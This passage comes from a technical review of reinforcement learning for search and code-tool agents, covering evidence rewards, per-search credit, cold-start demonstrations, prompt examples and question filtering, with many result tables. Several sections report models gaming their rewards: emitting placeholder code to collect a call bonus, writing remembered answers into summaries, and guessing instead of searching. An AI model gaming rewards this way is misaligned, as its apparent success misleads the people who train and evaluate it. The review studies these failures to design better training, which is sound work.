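Like Jin and colleagues, *SIGHT* (2026) rewards evidence when the answer is wrong, here with 0.2, but adds a call bonus of 0.1. The bonus makes a correct answer with a search worth more than one from memory, which the evidence reward alone does not do.

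### When a passage contains the answer but doesn't support it

All these designs treat a passage as evidence if it contains the right words. In one of the rollouts that Jin and colleagues print for the *Delicatessen* question, a model trained with a good search engine retrieved a passage saying that the film's North American release was "presented by Terry Gilliam". The model's second search returned an article about another animator, Joseph Barbera, and the model then answered "Terry Gilliam". String matching would count the first search as a success because the passage contains the reference answer, even though it doesn't say which animator's style the film follows.

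Two small studies estimated how often a passage contains the answer without supporting it. *Evidentiality-guided Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2021) examined 20 NQ questions where at least one of the top three retrieved passages contained the answer. For six of them, the passages with the answer gave no evidence for it. *Sufficient Context* (2024) tested string matching on 115 labelled examples. When the text contained the answer, it was sufficient to answer the question 87% of the time. String matching also missed 24% of the sufficient texts.

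String matching can still be useful with errors at this rate. Training should still move in the right direction if useful searches pass the test more often than useless ones, as in Rad and colleagues' experiments with faulty graders. The errors matter more on questions with several linked facts, where a search can find the final answer without finding any of the facts that connect it to the question.

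A string match can also accept the wrong evidence when the query itself contains the answer. *SmartSearch* (Wen, Dong and Dou, 2026) describes a model that was asked which actor in *An Annapolis Story* was born on 15 February 1914. The model suspected Kevin McCarthy, which was correct, but it searched for his birth date without adding the word "actor" and got an article about the politician of the same name. It then failed to give the correct answer, although the article could easily pass a string match for his name.

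An alternative is to reward the model for finding documents that people have marked as evidence. *SEEDS* (2026) does this for HotpotQA, so a document about an intermediate fact earns a reward even if it doesn't mention the final answer. It neither rewards nor penalizes other documents that contain the answer. *Can David Beat Goliath?* (2026) argues that a model can earn rewards for single documents through one lucky find, and instead rewards how much of the full set of evidence the model has found. It avoids the cost of human annotation by having a language model write questions based on chains of linked documents, so the evidence for each question is known from the start.

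A second language model can also judge the search. *EG-GRPO* (2026) breaks the evidence for a question into separate claims and has that model find the earliest search result that explicitly supports each one. The model being trained earns a reward only the first time it finds each claim.

Wen and colleagues assess each query using a small judge model, which checks whether the query was necessary and returned what it was meant to find, and a rule against retrieving the same documents again. As in the design by Jin and colleagues, a wrong answer gains reward for each good query. In addition, a correct answer loses reward for each bad one. With a three-billion-parameter model already trained on demonstrations and preferred searches, this reward raised average exact match on four question sets from 34.8% to 35.8%. Rewriting bad queries during training, without the reward, raised it to 35.1%.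 Using both raised it to 37.5%, a larger gain than the two separate gains added together.

Some methods check the model's notes instead of the retrieved passages. The survey by Lin and colleagues describes AutoRefine, which gives a reward if the answer appears in the model's own summary of its search results. A model could get this reward by writing down an answer it remembered. *SEEDS* prevents this by counting only text that the search program inserted. R-Search, also in the survey, tests whether the collected evidence is usable by having a separate model answer the question from it and scoring that answer with token F1.

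### Crediting the search that found the evidence

In *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (October 2026), Huang, Hou and colleagues compared string matching with a stricter test and varied which part of the rollout got the credit. They generated 14,000 training questions from linked facts in Wikipedia and recorded the passages that support each step. All runs used the chat-tuned model Qwen3-4B, GRPO with five rollouts per question, and token F1 as the answer reward.

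Their stricter test, coverage, is the share of a question's steps for which the model has retrieved the supporting passages. One question is which dynasty the father of Burma's monarch from 1171 to 1174 belonged to. The steps are to identify the monarch, identify his father and find the father's dynasty. A model's first search returned a passage on the monarch, Naratheinkha, and one on Narathu of the Pagan dynasty, but no passage establishing that Narathu was his father. This covered the first and third steps, so coverage was 2/3. A third test, which counts a step only if the steps it depends on also count, gave 1/3. Under every test, a search earns credit only for progress beyond earlier searches.

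Huang and colleagues then used this credit in two ways. One adds a quarter of the total progress to the reward for the whole rollout, so it affects every token. The other keeps the reward unchanged and adds an advantage only to the words of the query that made the progress. The table gives average token F1 over 3,197 questions from seven datasets. With the outcome-only reward, the average was 51.25.

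| Test for evidence | Added to the whole rollout's reward | Added to the query |
|---|---|---|
| The answer appears in the text | 52.66 | 53.51 |
| Coverage | 52.64 | 54.34 |
| Coverage in order of dependence | 52.82 | 52.96 |

Every version beat the outcome-only reward, including string matching with a simple bonus. The bonus may have helped here because, unlike the one in the study by Jin and colleagues, it was available even when the answer was wrong, though the two studies also used different models and training questions.

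Adding the credit to the query did better under all three tests. It directly addresses the problem that GRPO penalises good searches in failed rollouts. Suppose the first searches of five rollouts achieve coverage of 2/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0 and 0. If we standardise these values as GRPO does and multiply them by Huang and colleagues' weight of 0.5, the queries get extra advantages of about +0.72, +0.12, +0.12, −0.48 and −0.48, before an adjustment for length. The best query gets +0.72 even if its rollout ends in a wrong answer.

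To test whether the credit had to go to the right search, Huang and colleagues shuffled the credits among rollouts of the same question at the same step. F1 dropped from 54.34 to 52.22 with coverage and from 53.51 to 50.39 with string matching, which is below the outcome-only result. On questions that need several facts, the drop was 3.7 points with coverage and 4.8 with string matching, compared with 0.4 and 1.4 on single-fact questions.

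When all of a model's answers to a question score the same, evidence rewards can also give GRPO a training signal it would otherwise lack, but this explains little of the gain. Huang and colleagues got an F1 of 52.07 when they gave coverage credit only for such questions, and 54.02, close to the full result, when they gave it only for the others. In a sample of their saved rollouts, 332 of 768 groups had tied answer scores, and string matching would have broken the tie in only 49.

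These results are the best evidence that an evidence reward can help, because the runs shared their questions, training budget and starting model. But they come from one small model, with one score per condition, and the researchers used the same seven test sets to make development decisions. The 3.1-point gain from coverage is fairly convincing, but the 0.8-point difference between coverage and string matching could be due to chance.

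However, crediting the query gives the model no direct reason to search instead of answering from memory, because it compares searches only with other searches at the same step. It teaches the model which query to write, and could reduce tool avoidance only indirectly, by making searches more successful. A bonus for the whole rollout does favour searching, because a rollout that never searches can't earn it. None of the models in this study was avoiding its search engine, and the average number of searches barely changed, from 2.45 with the outcome-only reward to 2.55 with coverage credit.

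### Finding evidence and using it

Huang and colleagues also tested their models on 1,200 questions made in the same way as the training questions. Coverage credit raised average coverage from 27.5% to 32.0% and reduced the number of questions for which the model found no evidence from 616 to 551. But models trained with and without the credit gave about equally good answers when they had found the same share of the evidence, so the credit helped the model find more evidence but did not improve how it used that evidence.

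Two methods try to directly reward models for using search results. *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents* (2026) computes how probable the reasoning and query that a model wrote after a search were with the search results visible and with them hidden. If hiding the results makes no difference, the model was probably relying on memory, and the step receives little reward. *Search-G1* (2026) separately estimates whether the model could have answered without searching and whether its answer depends on the retrieved evidence, so two correct rollouts can earn different rewards.

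Rewarding a model when its answer depends on the tool's results would remove the advantage of finding evidence and ignoring it. But a misleading passage can change an answer as much as a helpful one, so this dependence is worth rewarding only together with correct answers.

### Step-level credit compared with an outcome-only reward

More detailed credit doesn't reliably produce better models. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (Zhao et al., May 2026) compares the outcome-only reward with three methods that give each search its own credit. GiGPO compares steps taken from similar situations in different rollouts. IGPO rewards a search for raising the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. Tree-GRPO branches a rollout partway through and compares the branches.

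None of these is a string-matched evidence reward, so the results aren't a test of DeSA, though IGPO has a similar aim. The table shows average exact-match scores on five question sets for models that wrote their searches in either JSON or the simpler Search-R1 tags.

| Model and search format | Outcome only | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, JSON | 49.5% | 47.2% | 49.1% | 44.6% |
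| Qwen2.5-7B chat-tuned, JSON | 45.2% | 44.6% | 33.8% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, tags | 42.4% | 45.4% | 42.9% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B chat-tuned, tags | 39.6% | 41.2% | 38.1% | 41.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B raw, tags | 45.5% | 43.5% | 29.7% | 40.5% |

The outcome-only reward had the best average in three of the five settings, though by less than a point in two of those three. The ranking of the rewards also depended on whether the search engine's collection contained the evidence for the training questions.

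Zhao and colleagues examined how each method changed the models' searches, using rollouts from the Qwen3-8B models that used JSON. At each step, they had the untrained model write a query from the same history and compared its results with those of the trained model's query. In the next table, recall is the share of supporting documents found, and overlap is the share of documents that earlier searches had already returned.

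| Training method | Searches per question | Recall, untrained → trained | Overlap, untrained → trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 2.00 | 41.7% → 37.2% | 7.9% → 4.2% |
| GiGPO | 1.67 | 40.0% → 49.6% | 7.6% → 10.5% |
| IGPO | 3.00 | 43.6% → 43.1% | 36.0% → 40.2% |
| Tree-GRPO | 2.05 | 42.6% → 39.8% | 8.7% → 26.5% |

GiGPO produced much better queries but fewer of them. Zhao and colleagues attribute the smaller number to its discounting, which favours short rollouts by giving more reward to steps near the end. IGPO instead taught the model to keep searching, even though about 40% of what it retrieved was repetition, because the rewards for individual searches dominate the update when an answer is wrong. The outcome-only model wrote queries with lower recall than the untrained model's, but it repeated itself least.

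A step-level reward can also have opposite effects on different models. The raw Qwen2.5 model trained with IGPO averaged 1.00 searches per question and had the lowest score in the comparison. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a weaker model's estimate of the correct answer's probability is too noisy to show which searches helped.

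## Demonstrations before reinforcement learning

A reward can reinforce only the searches a model makes. A model that almost never searches, or whose searches are mostly malformed, learns little from a bonus or an evidence reward. A cold start avoids this problem by training the model on demonstrations of tool use before reinforcement learning.

### What a cold start changes

Supervised training makes the model more likely to produce each token of a recorded solution, including the tags and query of any search. This works even if the model never searches on its own.

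The model of the decision to search shows how much difference this makes. If a share d of the demonstrations search and the model searches with probability s, supervised training moves z, the difference between the scores for searching and answering, along

gradient on z = d − s

Suppose the model searches in 2% of rollouts and every demonstration contains a search. The gradient from training on the demonstrations is then 0.98. In reinforcement learning, even if searching gives the right answer 50% of the time and answering from memory only 35%, the gradient is 0.02 × 0.98 × 0.15, or about 0.003, which is over 300 times smaller.

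The supervised gradient reaches zero when the model uses tools as often as the demonstrations do, so the share of demonstrations that use a tool roughly sets the model's tool-use rate at the start of reinforcement learning. Consistent with this, the models that Kang and colleagues trained began reinforcement learning using tools about as often as their demonstrations did.

Demonstrations need to make searches more reliable as well as more frequent. In the earlier example, 40% of searches are malformed, so searching gives the right answer 30% of the time, compared with 35% for memory. If demonstrations raised the search rate to 60% but 40% of searches were still malformed, the gradient in reinforcement learning would be 0.6 × 0.4 × (−0.05) = −0.012, and training would lower the search rate again. If they also cut malformed searches to 5%, searching would be right 47.5% of the time and the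 gradient would be +0.03. The chance that a group of eight rollouts contains a successful search would rise from 4.7% before demonstrations to 93%.

### How researchers make demonstrations

Some researchers create demonstrations by editing existing solutions. *ReTool* started with written mathematics solutions that human experts and DeepSeek-R1 had checked. It automatically replaced manual calculations with code and the interpreter's output, discarded solutions with inconsistent formatting or a wrong final answer, and trained the model on the rest for two passes through the data.

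To make calculator demonstrations, Xu and Wang used a program that looked for a wrong arithmetic step in each Countdown solution, corrected it and inserted a calculator call at that point. A model already trained on Countdown then wrote several continuations, and the program kept the shortest with a correct answer. If a solution was already right, the program added a call that confirmed the result. The model trained on these demonstrations solved 35.8% of new problems on its first attempt, compared with 26.4% for a model trained without the calculator.

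Other researchers collect demonstrations by recording stronger models as they use the tools. In *DeepEyesV2*, Hong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer questions about images by writing Python and searching the web. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the demonstrations. A program ran each tool call and returned the output, so the models could continue from real results. Hong and colleagues kept a demonstration only if the final answer was correct and all the code ran without errors.

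They also selected questions by difficulty. The model they planned to train, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, attempted each question eight times, and they dropped any it got right more than twice. It then tried the remaining questions with tools. They used the ones it solved for reinforcement learning and the ones it still failed for the cold start. This division makes sense because the model learns nothing from a question under GRPO when every rollout fails, but a demonstration can still teach it how to solve that question.

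If the demonstrations contain only error-free code, the model never sees how to recover from a failed call. Su and colleagues blamed this gap for the superficial tool calls in one of their runs. *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* (2026) therefore uses demonstrations in which a model first tries out its tools and later corrects its own mistakes. The researchers removed each part in turn and found that the trial calls helped most on easier tasks and the corrections helped most on harder ones.

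### A reasoning model that was slow to search

Jin and colleagues' experiment with the reasoning model that rarely managed to start a search shows how much the starting point matters. That model had already been trained on demonstrations, but they came from DeepSeek-R1 and taught long reasoning without a search engine. The table compares its average exact match with that of ordinary Qwen2.5 models and includes the same comparison at a larger size.

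| Starting model | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model, 7 billion parameters | 0.344 | 0.100 |
| Ordinary Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.434 | 0.420 |
| Reasoning model, 14 billion | 0.432 | 0.321 |
| Ordinary Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 0.459 | 0.491 |

After its training collapsed with GRPO, the smaller reasoning model scored 0.061 on NQ. An ordinary Qwen model of the same size scores more than twice that by answering from memory, so the collapsed model had lost more than the ability to search.

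At 14 billion parameters, both kinds of model learned to search, and the gap between them when trained with PPO shrank from 0.090 to 0.027. Jin and colleagues suggest that the ordinary model stayed ahead because it wrote better queries. The larger model may also have followed the search instructions more reliably from the start.

The scores for the ordinary models are identical to those from Jin and colleagues' runs with a format reward, so these runs probably rewarded correct formatting as well as correct answers. If so, the smaller reasoning model was slow to search even though it earned extra reward for using the tags correctly. None of the models had seen demonstrations of searching, so the experiment doesn't show how much training on them first would have helped.

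### Code agents with and without a cold start

Hong and colleagues tried reinforcement learning without demonstrations. Early in training, Qwen2.5-VL occasionally wrote Python, but the code was often buggy or failed to run. As expected in tool avoidance, the model gradually stopped writing code and settled on short reasoning followed by an answer.

They then added the call bonus from *DeepEyes*. The model began to write code that ran, but eventually wrote exactly one block per question, usually containing only placeholder comments. The same bonus had kept the *DeepEyes* model zooming usefully without any demonstrations. The bonus may have been enough for zooming but not for code because a zoom needs only the position of a region, while a program can fail in many more ways.

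After the cold start, Hong and colleagues went back to rewarding only correct answers and formatting, and the model kept using its tools. It also learned to open web pages from its own code, which no demonstration had shown. On a new test that combines perception, search and reasoning, it scored 28.3%, compared with 22.3% for the starting model with the same search tools. The demonstrations may not fully explain these results, because Hong and colleagues had also selected training questions on which tools helped.

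In *ReTool*, a model with 32 billion parameters solved 26.7% of AIME 2024 problems before training, 40.9% after the demonstrations and 67.0% after reinforcement learning. A version trained by reinforcement learning to reason only in text reached 40.0%, about the same as the model trained only on demonstrations. Reinforcement learning added the larger share of the gain, but the paper has no run with tools that skips the demonstrations, so these figures don't show whether reinforcement learning would have worked without them.

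In *ASTER*, where the demonstrations did vary, the model kept using its interpreter heavily only when the demonstrations contained many calls to it. But demonstrations aren't always necessary, since the raw models in *Agent RL Scaling Law* learned to run code without any.

### Distilling a search agent into a tiny model

The clearest comparison for search comes from *Can Compact Language Models Search Like Agents?* (Kotoge, Nishimura and Ma, 2025), which started from a chat-tuned Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters. That model averaged 0.006 exact match on the seven Search-R1 question sets. Its teacher, a three-billion-parameter Search-R1 model, averaged 0.353.

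They tried two kinds of cold start, ordinary supervised training on the teacher's rollouts and distillation, in which the small model also learns to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next token. Distillation gives the small model more information, because it includes the probabilities of plausible tokens that don't appear in the rollout. In both cases, they kept only rollouts with correct answers, which worked better than using all of them.

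The full method, Distillation-Guided Policy Optimization (DGPO), keeps using the teacher during reinforcement learning. A correct answer gets a reward of 1, while a wrong one gets a penalty that grows with the difference between the small model's token probabilities and the teacher's. The model therefore has to imitate the teacher only when its own attempt fails.

| Training | Single-fact questions | Linked facts | All seven sets |
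|---|---|---|---|
| PPO only | 0.376 | 0.134 | 0.238 |
| Demonstrations only | 0.370 | 0.204 | 0.275 |
| Demonstrations, then PPO | 0.371 | 0.227 | 0.289 |
| Distillation only | 0.378 | 0.238 | 0.298 |
| Distillation, then PPO | 0.397 | 0.238 | 0.306 |
| DGPO without its cold start | 0.410 | 0.253 | 0.320 |
| DGPO | 0.420 | 0.260 | 0.329 |

A cold start from demonstrations raised the final PPO score from 0.238 to 0.289, and a cold start from distillation raised it to 0.306. The gain from demonstrations came entirely from questions that need several linked facts. About half came from Bamboogle, the set of 125 questions, where the score rose from 0.073 to 0.250. Without Bamboogle, the average still rose by 0.030.

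The model trained with PPO alone still used its search engine. On NQ, its first query found text containing the answer 71.1% of the time, slightly more often than the teacher's. On MuSiQue, it made 1.68 searches per question, compared with 2.45 after distillation and 2.64 after DGPO. So an outcome-only reward was enough to get even this weak model to search, and the cold start mainly helped it keep searching when a question needed more than one search.

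When the teacher's penalty was present throughout, the cold start added only 0.009 to the score, but it made training more stable. Without the cold start, the score was 0.320 just before training collapsed at around step 800. The full method remained stable for more than 1,000 steps. When Kotoge and colleagues replaced PPO with GRPO, training collapsed early even with the cold start and the teacher's guidance.

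The results were similar for a one-billion-parameter Llama model with an eight-billion-parameter teacher. The smaller model averaged 0.250 with PPO alone, 0.347 with distillation alone and 0.389 with DGPO.

### What models learn by imitation alone

*R1-Searcher* tested whether reinforcement learning is needed when demonstrations can teach a model to search, by training the same starting models with one method or the other. The chat-tuned seven-billion-parameter Qwen model produced 4,768 demonstrations, of which 4,268 included a search, and supervised training ran for three epochs. The scores below are averages over HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and Bamboogle. An answer counts as correct if it contains the reference answer, so wordy answers aren't penalised.

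| Starting model | Demonstrations only | Reinforcement learning only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 50.1% | 60.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 48.2% | 58.2% |

The supervised models did search, but their searches were less relevant and came at worse moments. On a question about when the last king from Britain's House of Hanover died, the model trained on demonstrations wrongly identified the king from memory as George III. It searched only for the date of his death and answered 29 January 1820. The model trained by reinforcement learning first searched for the last king, found William IV and then searched for the date of his death, which gave the correct answer of 20 June 1837.

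The supervised model relied on memory for the fact that mattered and searched for a detail. Its tool-use rate wouldn't reveal this mistake, because it did search. Supervised training rewards a model for writing text like the demonstrations, whether or not its searches lead to the right answer, whereas reinforcement learning penalises a confident false memory whenever it produces a wrong answer.

The comparison in *R1-Searcher* isn't entirely fair to demonstrations. The demonstrations came from a model about the same size as the one being trained, and a stronger teacher might have shown better searching. The reinforcement learning also included the first stage, which gave a bonus for calling the search tool. The paper tests the two methods separately, so it doesn't measure how well they work in sequence.

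In Xu and Wang's experiments, the best version of reinforcement learning after a cold start used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards groups whose rollouts are all right or all wrong. Training with DAPO raised first-attempt accuracy from 35.8% to 66.0%, but the share of problems the model solved at least once in 16 attempts rose only from 73.7% to 76.6%. Reinforcement learning mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. If this also holds for search, the demonstrations have a lasting influence, because they help determine which strategies the model can find.

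### Why the habit can fade

A cold start doesn't change the reward that follows it, so a model can still stop using a tool if answering from memory earns more reward. The visual agents that Su and colleagues and Kim and colleagues trained had both learned to use their tools before reinforcement learning, and both largely stopped using them when the reward depended only on the answer.

Researchers can, however, keep supplying examples after reinforcement learning has begun, either in the prompt or as extra supervised updates.

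### Worked examples in the prompt

A language model can often copy a format from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Ye, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Tool Use in Large Language Models*, use such examples in place of a cold start. They took three questions from the web and had GPT-5.2 write a solution to each, with reasoning, searches and an answer in the right tags. They put these examples at the start of every training prompt.

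The examples make well-formed searches more likely from the first step, so GRPO has successful searches to reinforce. Ye and colleagues trained the model on NQ questions with three examples in the prompt, then two, then none, using a different part of the dataset at each stage. Responses became shorter when the last examples were removed, then grew again. The number of valid tool calls rose during this final stage, so the seven-billion-parameter model had learned to search without the examples.

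The reward gives a weight of 0.8 to exact match and 0.2 to formatting, so it doesn't depend only on the outcome. The formatting score drops by 0.1 if the rollout contains no search, which lowers the reward by 0.02. In the running example, searching would yield 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.24 and answering from memory 0.8 × 0.35 − 0.02 = 0.26, so the penalty alone wouldn't make searching worthwhile. But when all the answers to a question are correct, GRPO magnifies small differences in reward, so even 0.02 pushes the model towards searching.

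At three billion parameters, the trained models averaged 40.16% exact match over five question sets, compared with a published result of 31.10% for Search-R1. At seven billion, they averaged 49.12%, compared with a published 41.78% for ParallelSearch, another search agent.

Part of these gains may come from a better search engine. Ye and colleagues describe theirs in one place as live Google search and in another as BM25. The Search-R1 scores they report for the smaller model are identical to those published by Jin and colleagues, whose agent searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Jin and colleagues also found that the search engine matters a great deal at test time. Switching a trained agent from exact E5 to Google raised its Bamboogle score from 0.424 to 0.560.

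The comparison with cold starts is also weaker than it looks. O²-Searcher, a three-billion-parameter agent that had a cold start, averaged 37.26%, 2.9 points below the model trained with worked examples. Almost all of that difference comes from TriviaQA, where O²-Searcher scored 59.7% and the other model scored 72.6%. On the other four datasets, O²-Searcher averaged 31.7% and the other model averaged 32.1%.

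For mathematics, Ye and colleagues report that their method scored 64.1% on AIME 2024 and 51.7% on AIME 2025, compared with 67.0% and 49.3% for *ReTool*. They list both methods under Qwen3-8B, but the *ReTool* figures match those *ReTool* originally reported for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The two methods therefore probably started from different models, so the similar scores don't show that worked examples can replace demonstrations.

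The schedule for removing the examples mattered. When Ye and colleagues added a one-example stage, so that the number went from three to two to one to none, the seven-billion-parameter model's score dropped from 75.4% to 20.8% on TriviaQA and from 53.6% to 26.8% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The model stopped within two search turns on over 80% of the questions. Ye and colleagues conclude that the extra stage encouraged it to stop too early.

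Stopping early can't fully explain the result on TriviaQA. The untrained model scored 40.8% without searching, so a model that had only stopped searching should have done better than 20.8%. The trained model's answers may have become malformed, but Ye and colleagues don't report how many were valid. They also don't report a run with the same reward and search engine but no examples, which would show how much the examples contributed.

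### Alternating supervised updates with reinforcement learning

In their June 2026 study of structural collapse, Hao and colleagues compared a cold start with several ways of adding supervision during reinforcement learning. The table gives average scores on BFCL-V3, the benchmark of conversations with several tool calls.

| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 12.5 |
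| Demonstrations only | 16.8 | 20.0 |
| GRPO only | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| GRPO with hints | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Demonstrations, then GRPO | 17.3 | 0.0 |
| GRPO alternating with corrections | 20.0 | 23.3 |
| The same, with written reflections | 25.8 | 19.5 |

A cold start prevented the collapse of the Qwen2.5 model, but GRPO then added only half a point to the score reached with demonstrations alone. For Qwen3, the cold start only delayed the collapse. The model did better for a while than with GRPO alone, then fell to zero. Hao and colleagues attribute this collapse to interference from the model's built-in reasoning mode, which they had tried to switch off.

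Alternating GRPO with corrections worked better for both models. Hao and colleagues gradually increased the share of reinforcement learning in the training. The corrections help because they cover exactly the questions on which every attempt failed, which give GRPO no learning signal. They also train the model on valid calls repeatedly, whereas a cold start does so only once.

Another language model wrote the reflections by reading the trained model's attempts and commenting on the good and bad decisions at each step. Training on these comments as well as the corrections raised the Qwen2.5 score by 5.8 points but lowered the Qwen3 score by 3.8, so their benefit is uncertain. For Qwen2.5, the corrections worked better with larger updates, at a learning rate ten times the lowest setting.

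The hints failed even though they resemble worked examples. Hao and colleagues put a description of how to solve the task in the prompt while the model generated its attempts, then removed it when they computed the update, so the model had to learn from text that it might have been very unlikely to write without the hint. Ye and colleagues avoid this mismatch by keeping their examples in the prompt during the update. The two studies also used different tasks and models, so this may not be the only reason their results differ.

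DGPO also supplies guidance when an attempt fails, but it needs a teacher model instead of a stored solution. TACA's replay needs neither because it reuses the model's own successful tool calls. It therefore requires fewer resources, but it can't help on a question the model has never solved.

A cold start tied the Qwen2.5 model to one way of writing calls even more than alternating training did. The model scored zero in ACEBench's own format after the cold start and again after GRPO, whereas it had kept some ability in that format after alternating training. Demonstrations in several formats might reduce this loss, but Hao and colleagues didn't test them.

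## Training questions that memory cannot answer

Besides adding bonuses, evidence rewards or demonstrations, researchers can change the training questions. If a model can't answer any of them from memory, it can earn reward only by searching, so rewarding only correct answers is enough to favour searching.

The model in the earlier example is right 30% of the time when it searches and 35% of the time from memory, so training makes it search less. On questions where memory is never right, the advantage of searching is +0.30 instead of −0.05. If the model searches half the time, the gradient is 0.25 × 0.30 = +0.075, even though the model is no better at searching than before. The gradient would still be tiny for a model that almost never searches, so that model would need a cold start even with better questions.

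### Filtering by closed-book accuracy

Researchers can build a set like this by filtering an existing one:

1. Sample several answers to each question from the model without its tools.
2. Discard the questions it often gets right.
3. Check that the search engine's collection contains the evidence for the rest.
4. Repeat the test during training, because the model learns some of the answers.

The table applies the first three steps to six invented results, with ten attempts of each kind per question.

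| Question | Right from memory | Right when searching | Evidence in the collection? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Norway | 10 | 7 | Yes | Discard |
| Second president of Namibia | 4 | 3 | Yes | Discard |
| Which of two novels came out first | 5 | 4 | Yes | Discard |
| Architect of a small-town library | 0 | 3 | Yes | Keep |
| Winner of a recent local election | 0 | 1 | Yes | Keep |
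| Founder of a defunct newspaper | 0 | 0 | No | Discard, or add a document |

Over all six questions, answering from memory is correct in 19 of 60 attempts and searching in 18 of 60, so training pushes the model slightly towards memory. On the two questions that remain after removing those that memory can answer, searching is correct in 4 of 20 attempts and memory in none. The average reward is lower on these two, but all of it comes from searching.

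The newspaper question does no harm at first, because every attempt fails. But no search can find the answer, so if the model later guesses it correctly, the reward will reinforce the guess.

*DeepResearcher* (2025), which trains a model to search the web, uses a strict version of this filter. Before training, it samples ten answers to each question from the model and discards the question if any of them contains the correct answer. Without this step, the paper argues, a model could seem to complete research tasks while relying on memory, and would then fail on new questions. Three quarters of the training examples require several linked facts.

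*Harnessing Uncertainty* (2025) describes a similar filter for a set of 17,000 questions drawn from HotpotQA, NQ and other sources. The filter discarded a question if any of five answers produced without search was correct. A second filter then ran a search workflow eight times on each question and removed those the workflow solved every time.

The filtering model in that case was Doubao-Seed-1.6, a large commercial model. Closed-book accuracy varies between models. If the filtering model can answer more questions from memory than the model being trained, it will discard some useful questions. If it can answer different ones, it may leave in questions that the model being trained can answer from memory.

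### What a filter misses

A few samples can't prove that a model doesn't know something. If a model has a 10% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly, it will get about 350 of them wrong in all ten samples, because 0.9^10 is about 0.35. Those questions would pass the ten-sample filter, but the model would still answer them correctly about 10% of the time in a new test.

*RECON* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning over long documents, tested three models on its 1,604 questions without the documents and removed the 190 that more than one model answered correctly. It warns that the same models' closed-book scores on the remaining 1,414 questions are too low, because the researchers used those models' failures to select the questions. Measuring closed-book accuracy after filtering requires fresh samples.

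*RECON* also prompted the models to decline to answer if they weren't confident. That suits a test of knowledge, but a filter for training data should make the model guess, because outcome-only training rewards lucky guesses too. When the model has to guess, questions with two possible answers will almost never pass a ten-sample filter. This is useful because a model can get half the reward on those questions by guessing.

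The fourth step matters because models learn to answer more questions from memory during training, as Tang and colleagues found. Repeating questions doesn't necessarily lead to tool avoidance, though it could make models rely more on memory. In a May 2026 study of how to train search agents, Zhao and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on either 9,000 questions five times or 45,000 questions once. With an outcome-only reward, the best model trained on the repeated set made 2.97 searches per question and scored 46.3%, compared with 2.09 searches and 43.3% for the model trained on the larger set. However, training on a small repeated set was less stable for some of the methods they tried.

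### Questions whose evidence is missing

Zhao and colleagues' main finding concerns the third step of the filter. They found that 295,331 of the documents marked as evidence in HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA were missing from the 2018 copy of Wikipedia that Search-R1 and many other agents search.

They had sampled 9,000 training questions from these three sets. For 3,321 of them, more than a third, the search engine could not return all the marked evidence. Nobody would expect a model to get these questions right. But the model they trained with an outcome-only reward, using eight rollouts per question, often did:

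| Result over the eight rollouts | Questions | What GRPO learns |
|---|---|---|
| Never correct | 1,624 | Nothing |
| Sometimes correct | 866 | To repeat whatever the correct rollouts did |
| Always correct | 831 | Nothing |

The 866 questions in the middle row make up almost 10% of the training set. Zhao and colleagues suspect that many of the correct answers were guesses from memory, which the update then reinforced. The corresponding counts for the three methods that give credit to individual searches were 890, 698 and 859.

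Some of these answers may have had proper support, because Zhao and colleagues looked only for the marked documents, and another article can contain the same fact. Luck can't easily explain the 831 questions that the model got right every time, so it must have known those answers or found them elsewhere.

Zhao and colleagues then added the missing documents and trained Qwen3-8B again with each method. The table shows how average exact match over five question sets changed when they trained with the repaired collection instead of the original. The last column gives searches per question in the tests with the repaired collection.

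| Training method | Tested with repaired collection | Tested with original collection | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 43.7% → 49.5% | 36.2% → 39.9% | 2.23 → 1.72 |
| GiGPO | 44.1% → 47.2% | 36.9% → 37.8% | 1.38 → 1.62 |
| IGPO | 43.7% → 49.1% | 36.4% → 40.5% | 1.67 → 2.99 |
| Tree-GRPO | 42.6% → 44.6% | 35.8% → 35.6% | 1.79 → 2.07 |

With the repaired collection at test time, the gains ranged from 2 to 6 points. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the collection matters more than the training method. That holds for the outcome-only reward and IGPO, which gained more than the 4.9-point gap between the best and worst methods, but not for the other two, which gained less. With the original collection at test time, the gains were smaller, and Tree-GRPO gained nothing.

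As a control, the researchers removed the 3,321 questions with missing evidence from the training set and trained again with each collection. The scores differed by only 0.22 to 1.03 points, so those questions must account for most of the original gap.

The control also shows that discarding these questions helps even without repairing the collection. The outcome-only model scored about 46% with either collection, over 2 points more than when it trained on all 9,000 questions with the original collection, which fits the idea that rewarded guesses do harm. The remaining 3.5 points probably come from having 3,321 more usable questions. However, these are differences between individual training runs, and the control suggests that two runs can differ by a point by chance.

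Missing evidence lowered accuracy but didn't cause tool avoidance. Every model still made more than one search per question on average, and the outcome-only model searched more after training with the incomplete collection. If a model searches, finds nothing useful and then guesses correctly, the reward reinforces the search along with the guess.

### Harder questions and more searching

*R1-Searcher* tested the effect of difficulty more directly. Its researchers first had a chat-tuned seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model attempt each question with a search engine. They called a question medium if the model needed 10 to 20 attempts to get it right and difficult if it needed more than 20. They then trained the raw model of the same size on two sets, one that included difficult questions and one that replaced them with medium ones.

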